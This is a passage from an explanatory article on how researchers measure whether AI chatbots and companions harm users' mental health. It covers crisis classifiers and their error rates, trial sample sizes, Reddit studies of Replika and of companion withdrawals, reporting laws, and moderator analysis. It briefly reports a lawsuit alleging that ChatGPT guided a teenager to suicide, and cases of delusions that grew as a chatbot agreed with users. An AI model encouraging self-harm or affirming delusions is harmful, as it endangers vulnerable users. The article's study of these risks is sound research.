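Emotional use was highly concentrated. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never had a conversation that triggered a given classifier for emotional use. The top tenth had them regularly, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. Because the sample included only power users, these figures don't show how common such use is among everyone on ChatGPT. Small random samples can miss use this concentrated. If one user in 1,000 talked to ChatGPT this way, a random sample of 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

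The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short survey, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. People could ignore the survey, which appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website even though voice conversations had at first been available only on phones. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for around 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations with emotional content, which suggests that the classifiers were measuring something real.

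For most power users, the amount of emotional content stayed level or fell over time, but for a small group it rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives had caused the increase.

The study also shows how selection can mislead someone who has only platform records. In a separate set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional content 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. When the team randomly assigned people to voice or text, in the trial that Fang and colleagues describe, they found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional.

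Usage records from that trial can also mislead. People who started with less social contact tended to gain a little (a correlation of −0.07), which Phang and colleagues suggest may be regression to the mean. But they used ChatGPT slightly more (−0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose contact (−0.22), so someone could wrongly infer from usage that the most isolated people lost the most contact.

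### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of severe distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the same calculation gives the third:

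| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent, stated explicitly | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together because some people belong in more than one. By October 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, a Polish news report. If the shares had stayed the same, the numbers would now be 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users' behaviour changed.

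A weekly share doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if different people did each week.

The estimates also depend on classifiers, which make many mistakes when they look for something rare. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.1% of a million users are in crisis, and that a company has a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

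| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All users | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged users, or about 8%, are in crisis. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of users who are not in crisis, but there are so many of them that false flags outnumber correct ones by about eleven to one. If the company published the share of users flagged as its crisis rate, it would report 1.09% instead of 0.1%.

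A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. If the company believed the false-positive rate was 0.95%, the same calculation would give 0.16%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points would make the crisis look more than 50% more common than it is.

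OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful number of true cases. If 0.07% is the share of users flagged for psychosis or mania, false alarms can't exceed 0.07% of users, so the classifier must be far more specific than the one in the example. Even so, a false-positive rate of 0.035% would mean about half of those flagged weren't true cases.

Classifiers can also undercount. Chu and colleagues used one to find replies in which a chatbot set a boundary, disagreed with the user or suggested outside help. It caught only about 30% of them, although around 90% of its flags were correct, so counting the flagged replies would give about a third of the true number. Even a perfect classifier run on a company's records would miss a user who was having a manic episode but only asked ChatGPT for recipes.

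### Why prevalence is not an effect

Suppose that OpenAI's 0.07% is exactly right. It would still not show whether ChatGPT causes psychosis or mania, because very different effects could produce the same figure:

| | Would show signs without ChatGPT | Show signs with it | Effect on 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT has no effect | 0.07% | 0.07% | None |
| ChatGPT does harm on balance | 0.05% | 0.07% | 160,000 more people |
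| ChatGPT helps on balance | 0.10% | 0.07% | 240,000 fewer people |

OpenAI can observe only the middle column. Comparing it with the rate in the general population would not settle the matter, because people in distress may be especially likely to seek help from a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other mental health help. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

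A company can use prevalence figures for other purposes, such as deciding how many crisis specialists to consult or judging how much harm bad replies could do. If 1.2 million people a week discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT, a change that made its replies slightly worse could matter a great deal.

OpenAI also estimated that an update had made undesired replies 65% to 80% less common in sensitive conversations. This estimate is good evidence that ChatGPT's behavior changed, judged by the company's own guidelines, but not that users fared better. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

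### Why trials miss rare harms

Random assignment could in principle reveal whether a chatbot causes severe harm, but most trials are much too small. Suppose that none of the 981 people who completed the ChatGPT trial had a psychotic episode. A standard rule gives the highest rate that would be compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

highest compatible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of people = 3 ÷ 981 = 0.3%

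If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance that none of the 981 people in the trial would have an episode would be 0.997⁹⁸¹, or about 5%. The same rate among 800 million users would mean 2.4 million episodes, so finding none in the trial would offer little reassurance.

Comparing two groups takes far more people, because severe events also happen without a chatbot. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would have an episode during the trial without the chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% level, researchers need:

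people per group = 7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. Even with 47,000 people in total, the researchers would expect only about 24 episodes in one group and 47 in the other. The French trial of 12,365 adults, if split evenly into two groups, would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting such a doubling. An event ten times rarer would require about 235,000 people per group.

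Recruiting people at higher risk, whom many trials exclude, would reduce these numbers. But researchers who ask participants about suicidal thoughts have a duty to act on the answers, so a well-run trial will prevent some of the events it would otherwise have counted.

### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

Much of what the public knows about severe harm comes from individual cases, because trials are too small and company records are mostly closed. The Australian Psychological Society describes a lawsuit in which a family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Chu and colleagues cite clinical reports of people who needed psychiatric hospital care for delusions associated with AI.

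A case like this can establish what a chatbot said. If a transcript contains encouragement of self-harm, the product can produce it and its safeguards failed at least once. A company doesn't need to know how often this happens before fixing it. Lawsuits can be especially informative because a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal documents that no researcher could get. A full record might also show whether a delusion was present in the first conversation or developed over weeks as the chatbot agreed with the user.

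Individual cases can't establish how often chatbots cause such harm, because people who die or fall ill after using one might have done so anyway. Worldwide, roughly 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 80,000 suicides a year among 800 million people, or 1,500 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of the people who died would have talked to it in their last weeks, some about how they felt. Lawsuits and case reports also leave out any deaths that a chatbot prevented.

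A case report is stronger evidence of harm when the event would otherwise be rare. Doctors linked thalidomide to severe limb defects from a fairly small number of births because such defects were extremely rare without the drug. Depression and suicide are much more common, so a case report of either is weaker evidence that a chatbot was the cause. A case is more persuasive if someone with no history of delusions develops one that closely follows what the chatbot told them, recovers after quitting the chatbot and relapses after returning to it.

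A court may also have to decide whether a product contributed to one person's death and whether the company was careless, while researchers and regulators need to know what happens across all users. Many cases end without a ruling on either question. In August 2026, according to Geo News, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed them to addict children. A settlement that large shows that Meta took the claims seriously, but it doesn't establish how many children were harmed.

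### Replika users on Reddit

Researchers without access to company records can look for changes in what users write elsewhere. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this with Reddit posts. They found 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in the main Replika forum, and collected everything they posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum.

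The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: people who posted about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not AI. They used each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress to calculate a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would be in the Replika group, and compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two groups.

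Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any measured characteristic from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD. The remaining difference is just below the researchers' chosen limit of 0.25 SD, but other researchers often aim for 0.1 SD.

To deal with differences that remained, they used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the share of lonely-sounding posts rises from 2.0% to 3.0% among Replika users, and from 2.0% to 2.4% among similar people who don't use it:

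estimated effect = (3.0 − 2.0) − (2.4 − 2.0) = 0.6 percentage points

Any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being lonelier by temperament, cancels out. The method works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

In the real data, posts expressing loneliness increased by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group, and posts expressing suicidal thoughts increased by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. Signs of depression and stress also rose relative to all three groups. But Replika users' writing also focused more on relationships between people, which the researchers consider a good sign, and the tone of their grief-related language became more positive than in two of the comparison groups. In interviews with 18 users of companion apps, people described both emotional support and withdrawal from others.

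The increases in distress are concerning, but they are weak evidence that Replika caused them. The most serious problem is that the analysis separates "before" from "after" at a person's first post in a Replika forum, not their first conversation with Replika. Someone might use the app happily for a year and join a forum only when something goes wrong. In February 2023, for example, Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users may have come to Reddit because they were upset about the change. The analysis would then count their distress over losing the feature as an effect of using Replika.

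Like a within-person model, the method also can't remove the effect of an event such as a divorce, which could lead someone both to try Replika and to write lonelier posts. Since the researchers collected people's whole Reddit history, the "after" period would also include posts in the Replika forums, where people often explain that they wanted a companion because they were lonely. Their posts may therefore mention loneliness more often even if they don't feel lonelier.

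Classification errors may also have affected the results. The classifiers for loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts were right about 90% of the time in tests, but the changes they detected were mostly around one percentage point. False alarms could produce a change of that size if posts about a beloved chatbot contain words that the classifiers treat as signs of distress.

### When a companion disappears

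Changes to the chatbots themselves are easier to date. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. In eleven of these, the company withdrew a whole service, a character or a model, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025. In others, the company restricted how much people could talk to a companion or what they could talk about. Character.AI, for instance, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025.

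For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each one. Using a method called interrupted time series analysis, they predicted from the earlier period how much distress people would have expressed without the change, then compared the prediction with what people wrote. They adjusted the prediction for trends in forums about films, mental health and Alexa.

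On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a disruption began, and the odds of stress rose by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. If 20 posts in every 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 22. The extra stress tended to fade over the following days.

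How a company made the change seemed to matter. Suicidal expression rose more when a disruption removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. These comparisons are imprecise because they cover only 19 events, and companies that offer help may differ in other ways from those that don't. Do and colleagues found no reliable difference for events affecting children or people with health problems, but few events affected these groups.

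Because the results describe forums rather than individuals, the share of distressed posts could rise after a disruption even if nobody had become more distressed. This could happen if upset users who normally never post started to do so while contented users stayed silent. The average response may also be exaggerated, because the researchers included a disruption only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, except where people lost access completely.

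### Withdrawals and age limits as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes who uses a product for reasons unrelated to how individual users are doing. If a company closes because it runs out of money, its users lose their companions whether they were thriving or in crisis. This removes some of the selection bias that affects surveys.

But a withdrawal shares a problem with short deactivation trials, because its early effect combines distress at the loss with the effect of living without the chatbot. Suppose that on the 8-to-32 loneliness scale, living without a companion eventually makes people 1 point less lonely. Losing it also makes them 3 points lonelier at first, and this distress halves every two weeks:

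| Time since withdrawal | Distress at the loss | Effect of living without it | Change researchers observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 weeks | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 weeks | +0.75 | −1.0 | −0.25 |
| 8 weeks | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Researchers who stopped after two weeks, as Do and colleagues did, would find that people were lonelier without the companion, while those who continued for eight weeks would find that people were less lonely without it. Both findings would be correct, but only the later one helps answer whether people are better off without such a product in the long run.

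Age limits allow a sharper comparison because they separate people who are otherwise much alike. When Character.AI restricted open-ended chat to adults, someone aged 17 years and 11 months lost access, while someone two months older kept it. Researchers could compare people just below and just above the limit, a method called regression discontinuity. This method would work poorly if many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. Turning 18 may also coincide with leaving school or moving away from home. The result would apply to people of about 18, who may respond quite differently from 13-year-olds.

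Researchers could avoid measuring the shock of losing a companion by studying people who never had one. After Character.AI's restriction, some 14-year-olds who would have started using the service could not. Surveys of all 14-year-olds, repeated over several years, might reveal the effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. But the effect would be hard to detect if few of them would have used the service. For example, if 5% would have used it and each would have lost 0.20 SD of wellbeing, the restriction would raise the average for the whole age group by only 0.01 SD.

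### What companies must report

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is AI if users might otherwise think it is human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break.

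As signed in October 2025, the law also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. Each report must describe the operator's procedures and state how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The office must publish the data, which can't include personal information.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. The company in the earlier example, with a million users and a classifier that is 99% specific, would refer 10,890 people if it acted on every flag. A competitor with equally troubled users and a specificity of 99.9% would refer only 1,899, because it would raise a tenth as many false alarms. A reader might assume that the competitor's users were safer or that it was neglecting them. To make the numbers comparable, companies would also need to report how many users they have and their classifiers'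 error rates. Even then, the comparison would show how common troubled users were, not whether the chatbots had harmed them.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked broader questions when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies send their answers to the FTC rather than to the public, and publication can take years. The FTC began a similar inquiry into social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Neither the FTC's orders nor the California law requires companies to follow up with users who leave or to give independent researchers access to their records.

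## Testing which users are helped and which are harmed

In a randomised trial, researchers can estimate a chatbot's effect separately for different groups, such as lonely and sociable participants, and compare the results. Published trials report a good deal about which participants fared worst, but much less about which ones the chatbot harmed.

### Telling a moderator from a predictor

Suppose that half the people in a trial are lonely when they join. After a month, average loneliness on the 8-to-32 scale is:

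| At the start | With the chatbot | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 24.4 | 24.0 | +0.4 |
| Not lonely | 16.4 | 16.0 | +0.4 |

People who started out lonely end the month 8 points lonelier than the others, with or without the chatbot. The chatbot adds 0.4 points of loneliness for both the lonelier and the less lonely users. Starting loneliness therefore strongly predicts how lonely people end up, but it does not moderate the chatbot's effect. A warning aimed only at lonely users would miss the others, whom the chatbot harms just as much.

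A regression separates the two roles:

loneliness at the end = 16.0 + (0.4 × chatbot) + (8.0 × lonely at start) + (0 × chatbot × lonely at start)

"Chatbot" is 1 for people who have the chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and "lonely at start" is coded the same way. The 8.0 measures how well starting loneliness predicts the outcome. Only the last number, the interaction, measures moderation. If the chatbot had raised lonely people's scores by 1.4 points instead of 0.4, the interaction would be 1.0.

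Whether a characteristic is a moderator can depend on whether researchers express the effect in relative or absolute terms. If a chatbot raised the share of people who become severely lonely from 20% to 30% among those with depression, and from 2% to 3% among those without, the risk would grow by half in both groups, so depression would not moderate the relative effect. But the chatbot would add ten severely lonely people for every 100 with depression and only one for every 100 without, and a regulator deciding whom to protect needs these absolute figures.

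### Who responded most in the trials

In their trial of warmer and colder chatbots, Kirk and colleagues related participants' age, religion, ethnicity, previous AI use and other characteristics to how they responded over the month. They report that 33 of 34 effects survived a strict correction for multiple testing. Each effect links one characteristic to one outcome, so a single characteristic can account for several of the 33. They ran 104 tests when they looked for interactions, so the 34 were probably links that had already passed a milder correction. If so, the share of all tests that were significant was lower than 33 in 34.

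Some of the differences between groups of users were large. Compared with people who had rarely or never used AI, heavy users felt 11 points sadder on a 100-point scale when each week's conversations ended, and were 20 points more likely to want AI company in future. Religious people relied on the chatbot about 7 points more than secular people did. People who joined the trial enthusiastic about friendly AI often scored more than 15 points higher than sceptics.

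These characteristics are predictors, because everyone in the trial talked to an AI system. Heavy users may have wanted AI company more at the end because they had wanted it more at the start. The adjustments Kirk and colleagues list for this analysis include a broad split between enthusiasts and sceptics, but not each person's starting answer. Some people also rate everything higher, which would make them look more attached, reliant and eager for AI company all at once.

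Participants with worse social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging but were more likely to want AI company in future, by about 3 points each per standard deviation. Isolated people may be drawn back to something they don't much enjoy, or people with few friends may be more open to company of any kind. Neither figure shows that a warmer chatbot affected isolated people more than it affected others.

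To test that, the researchers compared everyone else in the trial with the people who had both a warmer chatbot and personal conversations, and checked whether the difference depended on participants' characteristics. None of the 104 statistical interactions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers conclude that vulnerable groups respond more strongly to AI in general, rather than to the features of companion chatbots. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that anyone responded to AI in general, and the lack of significant interactions is only weak evidence that the features don't affect vulnerable groups differently.

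The Replika trial did have a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano predicted in advance that vulnerable people would report a greater impact on their social lives. On the first day, they measured current mental-health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. They then used these measures and a clustering program to divide the 78 people who completed the trial with Replika into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The two groups did not differ significantly in reported impact (p = 0.40).

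That comparison involves only people who had Replika, so it tests whether vulnerability predicts the outcome. The researchers repeated it among people who played word games and again found no significant difference, but they did not test whether vulnerability mattered more with Replika than with the games. The outcome measure is also poor at detecting harm because it records how far an answer was from neutral but not in which direction. Vulnerable people who found Replika harmful would get the same score as others who found it equally helpful. The data are public, so someone could still run the missing test with a better outcome measure.

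The ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues has a different weakness: everyone in it used ChatGPT, so the user characteristics it studied are at best predictors of outcomes. The trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that people who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. The paper's first version also explored links with attachment tendencies and previous use of companion chatbots. Trust may not even be a predictor, because the researchers measured it at the end, when people who had become dependent on the chatbot might have come to trust it for that reason.

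The best candidate for a real moderator comes from the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues found that the break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (an interaction of −0.109, p = 0.021). If they measured account length in SD units, the effects of the break would be:

account 1 SD older than average = −0.10 − 0.11 = −0.21 SD of loneliness

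account 1 SD newer than average = −0.10 + 0.11 = +0.01 SD of loneliness

The researchers also tested whether the time people spent with AI each day made a difference, and detected none (p = 0.965). They reported both results without correcting for multiple tests, but the result for account length would narrowly pass a correction for two tests, which requires a p-value below 0.025. They had balanced the two groups on account length and daily use before the trial began, so they probably didn't pick these characteristics from a long list afterwards.

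Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more. But people chose when to open their accounts, and those who joined in 2023 may differ from those who joined in 2025 in their jobs, age or interest in technology. Account length could therefore help predict who benefits from a break without causing the benefit. The result for daily use is also less conclusive than its p-value makes it look. Its interval runs to about 0.09 SD in either direction, nearly as large as the average effect of the break, and the trial excluded people who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

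### Why trials rarely find moderators

Finding a moderator usually takes far more people than finding an average effect. Suppose a trial has two equal groups, and half the people in each are lonely. The effect among lonely people and the effect among the others are each estimated from half the participants, so each estimate has √2 times the chance error of the average effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the error by √2 again, so the difference has twice the error of the average effect.

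Chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To detect a difference as large as the average effect, researchers therefore need four times as many people. To detect one half as large, they need sixteen times as many. With subgroups of any size, the multiple is:

(average effect ÷ difference between subgroups)² ÷ (share in the subgroup × share outside it)

For a subgroup that contains 10% of participants and a difference as large as the average effect, this gives 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or about 11. A trial needs about 3,140 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.10 SD. The numbers for a difference between subgroups are:

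| Share of people in the subgroup | Difference of 0.10 SD | Difference of 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,600 | 50,200 |
| 10% | 34,900 | 139,600 |

How lonely people were at the start is an obvious moderator to test, but many of the trials are too small to test it well. In the Canadian student trial, which had about 100 people in each group, the estimated difference in the chatbot's effect between lonelier and less lonely students would have a margin of error of about ±0.56 SD before any adjustment. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, with 676 people in the main analysis, the margin would be about ±0.30 SD. Either trial could fail to detect that a chatbot helped lonelier people and harmed the rest.

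The trial by Kirk and colleagues could also have missed substantial differences in how users were affected, despite its 104 null results. About 1,820 people reached the end, and random assignment would have given roughly a fifth of them both a warmer chatbot and personal conversations. With 104 tests, the standard correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 104, or about 0.0005. If only one interaction were real, and half the participants had the relevant characteristic, the interaction would have to be about 0.5 SD to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. This estimate assumes that the outcome was measured once, without adjustment for starting scores. By comparison, having personal rather than political conversations changed average emotional health by only 0.09 SD.

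When a chatbot helps some people and harms others, a moderator can be easier to detect than the average effect. In the invented population where a tenth of users lose 0.60 SD of wellbeing and the rest gain 0.10 SD, the effects in the two groups differ by 0.70 SD. If a questionnaire could identify the harmed tenth perfectly before the trial, about 700 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would take nearly 35,000 to have the same chance of detecting the average effect of +0.03 SD.

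No questionnaire is that good. Suppose instead that isolated people make up a fifth of users and half of those harmed. A quarter of isolated people are then harmed, along with about 6% of the others, and the average effects are:

isolated people = (0.75 × 0.10) − (0.25 × 0.60) = −0.075 SD

everyone else = (0.9375 × 0.10) − (0.0625 × 0.60) = +0.056 SD

The difference is now only 0.13 SD, and detecting it takes about 11,400 people. The French trial, with 12,365 adults, would be just large enough if it had two equal groups. Adjusting for wellbeing at the start would reduce the required sample to about 4,100 if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8. Knowing who is isolated would be useful in this population because the chatbot harms isolated people on average, although three quarters of them would still gain from it.

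### How to run the test

Researchers should name the user characteristics they will test as moderators before they see the results, and state which group they expect to fare worse. Testing ten characteristics against three outcomes takes 30 tests. Even if the chatbot affected everyone alike, 30 independent tests would have a 79% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. A researcher who found one could easily think of an explanation for it afterward, such as a reason why divorced men would respond badly to chatbots.

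Researchers should also measure each moderator before assigning participants to groups, and keep it as a score where possible. Dividing people into "lonely" and "not lonely" at the middle of a scale treats someone just above the line the same as the loneliest person in the sample. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with loneliness, this split loses as much information as discarding 36% of the participants.

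The most common mistake is to test the effect in each subgroup and compare the p-values. Suppose that a chatbot appears to raise loneliness by 0.20 SD among people who live alone and by 0.10 SD among people who don't, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.09:

| | Effect | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Live with others | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
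| Difference | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The last row shows no good evidence that the chatbot affects people who live alone differently from people who don't. The first result is significant and the second isn't, but that doesn't show that the chatbot harms only people who live alone. Even when the effects are identical, if each subgroup has a 50% chance of producing a significant result, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them will.

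Testing the difference between two correlations can also strengthen a finding. Guingrich and Graziano noted that the link between wanting company and seeing the product as humanlike was significant for Replika (a correlation of 0.40) but not for word games (0.07). A direct test of the reported correlations gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the link is probably stronger for Replika. However, how humanlike a chatbot seems is not a measure of harm.

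Researchers who test several moderators should correct for the number of tests, publish every interaction with its confidence interval, and treat a first positive result as a reason to run another trial. If the account-length interaction in the trial by Zhao and colleagues is as large as they estimate, a second trial of the same size would have only about a 64% chance of finding it significant, and a lower chance if luck inflated the first estimate. Still, a new trial that named account length as its only moderator would be a much stronger test than one that searched through dozens of characteristics.

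### Searching with a causal forest

Researchers can't always predict which characteristics affect whether a chatbot helps or harms someone. They might not think to check, for example, whether the harm falls on people who are both young and newly single. But if they search through many characteristics, they can easily mistake chance for a pattern. Guingrich and Graziano used 29 characteristics to try to predict which of the 78 people with Replika would see it as humanlike. One method kept 20 characteristics and accounted for 75% of the variation. A more cautious method, which checks its predictions on people left out of the calculation, kept six and accounted for 35%. Mental-health vulnerability was a significant predictor in the first model but was not included in the second.

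A causal forest is a way of searching for moderators with some protection against this problem. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, describe how it works. For a chatbot trial, the steps would be:

1. The program draws a random subsample of participants and divides it into two halves.
2. In the first half, it tries many ways of splitting people in two, such as above and below a loneliness score of 20 or an age of 30. For each split, it estimates the chatbot's effect on both sides.
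3. It keeps the split with the highest score, then splits each side again in the same way until the groups become small.
4. It uses the second half to estimate the effect in each final group, by subtracting average wellbeing without the chatbot from average wellbeing with it.
5. It repeats all this with hundreds or thousands of different subsamples. Each round produces one "tree", and a person's predicted effect is the average of the predictions from all the trees.

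The score in the third step rewards splits that separate people with different effects, but penalises very uneven ones:

score = share on one side × share on the other × (difference between the two effects)²

Suppose that splitting by loneliness gives two equal groups with effects of −0.10 and +0.10 SD. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.010. Splitting by age gives a group with 10% of people and an effect of −0.27 SD, and a group with the other 90% and an effect of +0.03 SD. The gap between the effects is larger, but the score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.30² = 0.0081, so the program splits by loneliness.

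Using separate halves for splitting and estimation is called honest splitting. The program chooses the split that looks best, and a split often looks good partly by luck. If the effects were then estimated from the same people, that luck would be included in the estimated difference. Estimating from the second half avoids this bias because those people weren't used to choose the split.

Honest splitting leaves only half the subsample for finding the groups, which can reduce accuracy. Hou and Fernández-Loría tested it on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that it could take up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of a forest without it. The loss of accuracy was greatest when effects varied a lot and the data were good enough to show it. When differences were small or hard to detect, honest splitting worked reasonably well. They argue that researchers should choose according to their purpose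 rather than accept the software's default. The case for honest splitting is fairly strong in chatbot trials, where differences are likely to be small and a false alarm could lead a company to exclude people who benefit.

A forest will predict a range of effects even if the chatbot affects everyone alike, so researchers need to check the predictions against observed effects. In a simple calibration test, they take people whose data were not used to build the forest and group them by predicted effect. Within each group, they then compare people with and without the chatbot. Suppose the forest predicts an effect of −0.15 SD for the fifth of people expected to fare worst and +0.15 SD for the fifth expected to fare best, but the observed effects are −0.05 and +0.05. The observed gap is a third of the predicted one, so the predicted differences are too large. A ratio near one would suggest that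 the predictions are about right, and a ratio near zero that they are mostly noise.

The calibration test is also subject to chance error. With 2,000 participants, each fifth contains about 200 people with the chatbot and 200 without, so the margin of error for each observed effect is about ±0.20 SD. The gap in the example could then be due to chance, even if the chatbot's effect did not differ between users. A causal forest makes it easier to search for complicated moderators, but it does not reduce the number of people needed to confirm one.

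### What pooling trials adds

A single trial rarely has enough people to test moderators well, so researchers can combine individual records from several trials. In the invented population, researchers could combine ten chatbot trials of about 1,100 participants each to detect the difference in effect between isolated people and others, which no single trial could reliably detect.

Individual records are much more useful than published averages for testing which users are helped and which are harmed. Suppose a chatbot made students lonelier in one trial and older people less lonely in another. Age might explain the difference, but so might the control groups, if the students were compared with people texting a peer and the older people with those on a waiting list. With individual records, researchers can compare the chatbot's effect on younger and older people within each trial, where both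 age groups have the same type of control, and pool only those differences across trials.

Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, pooled four trials of two antidepressants, duloxetine and vortioxetine. They first estimated how the difference between the drugs' effects depended on patients' characteristics in each trial, using either a regression with interactions or a more flexible method such as a causal forest. They then combined the trials' estimates for each type of patient, allowing the true effect to differ from trial to trial. Even with four trials, they found no strong evidence that the better drug depended on any patient characteristic, except possibly age.

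They also calculated prediction intervals, which show the range of effects to expect in a new setting rather than the uncertainty about the average across past trials. A prediction interval is wider when trials disagree:

prediction interval = pooled effect ± multiplier × √(variance between trials + standard error²)

Suppose eight trials give a pooled benefit of 0.05 SD for isolated users, with a standard error of 0.04, and true effects vary between trials with an SD of 0.10. The confidence interval for the average effect runs from −0.03 to 0.13. The prediction interval, which uses a multiplier of about 2.45 for eight trials, runs from −0.21 to 0.31. A charity planning to offer isolated clients a new chatbot should use the prediction interval, because the new chatbot's effect might be closer to the worst of the eight than to the average.

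The antidepressant trials were unusually easy to combine because they all included the same two drugs. Existing chatbot trials compare Replika with word games, one ChatGPT voice with another, or a warm chatbot with a cold one, so pooling them would not estimate the effect of any specific treatment. The trials also measure loneliness and previous AI use in different ways. To pool their results, research teams would have to agree on a shared comparison and a few identical questions before starting their trials.

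Brantner and colleagues also assume that every kind of patient they make predictions for could have been in the trials. Chatbot trials that exclude people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts violate this assumption for the users clinicians worry about most. More such trials would make the estimates for everyone else more precise, but predictions for the excluded users would still be guesses based on people unlike them.

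## Designing a study that could identify who is harmed

Existing chatbot trials mainly estimate average effects, and most are too small to show how those effects differ between users. A trial meant to find out whom a chatbot harms has to be designed to measure those differences. For example, it could test whether using a companion chatbot for three months affects loneliness differently in isolated or depressed people than in everyone else.

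### Whom to recruit

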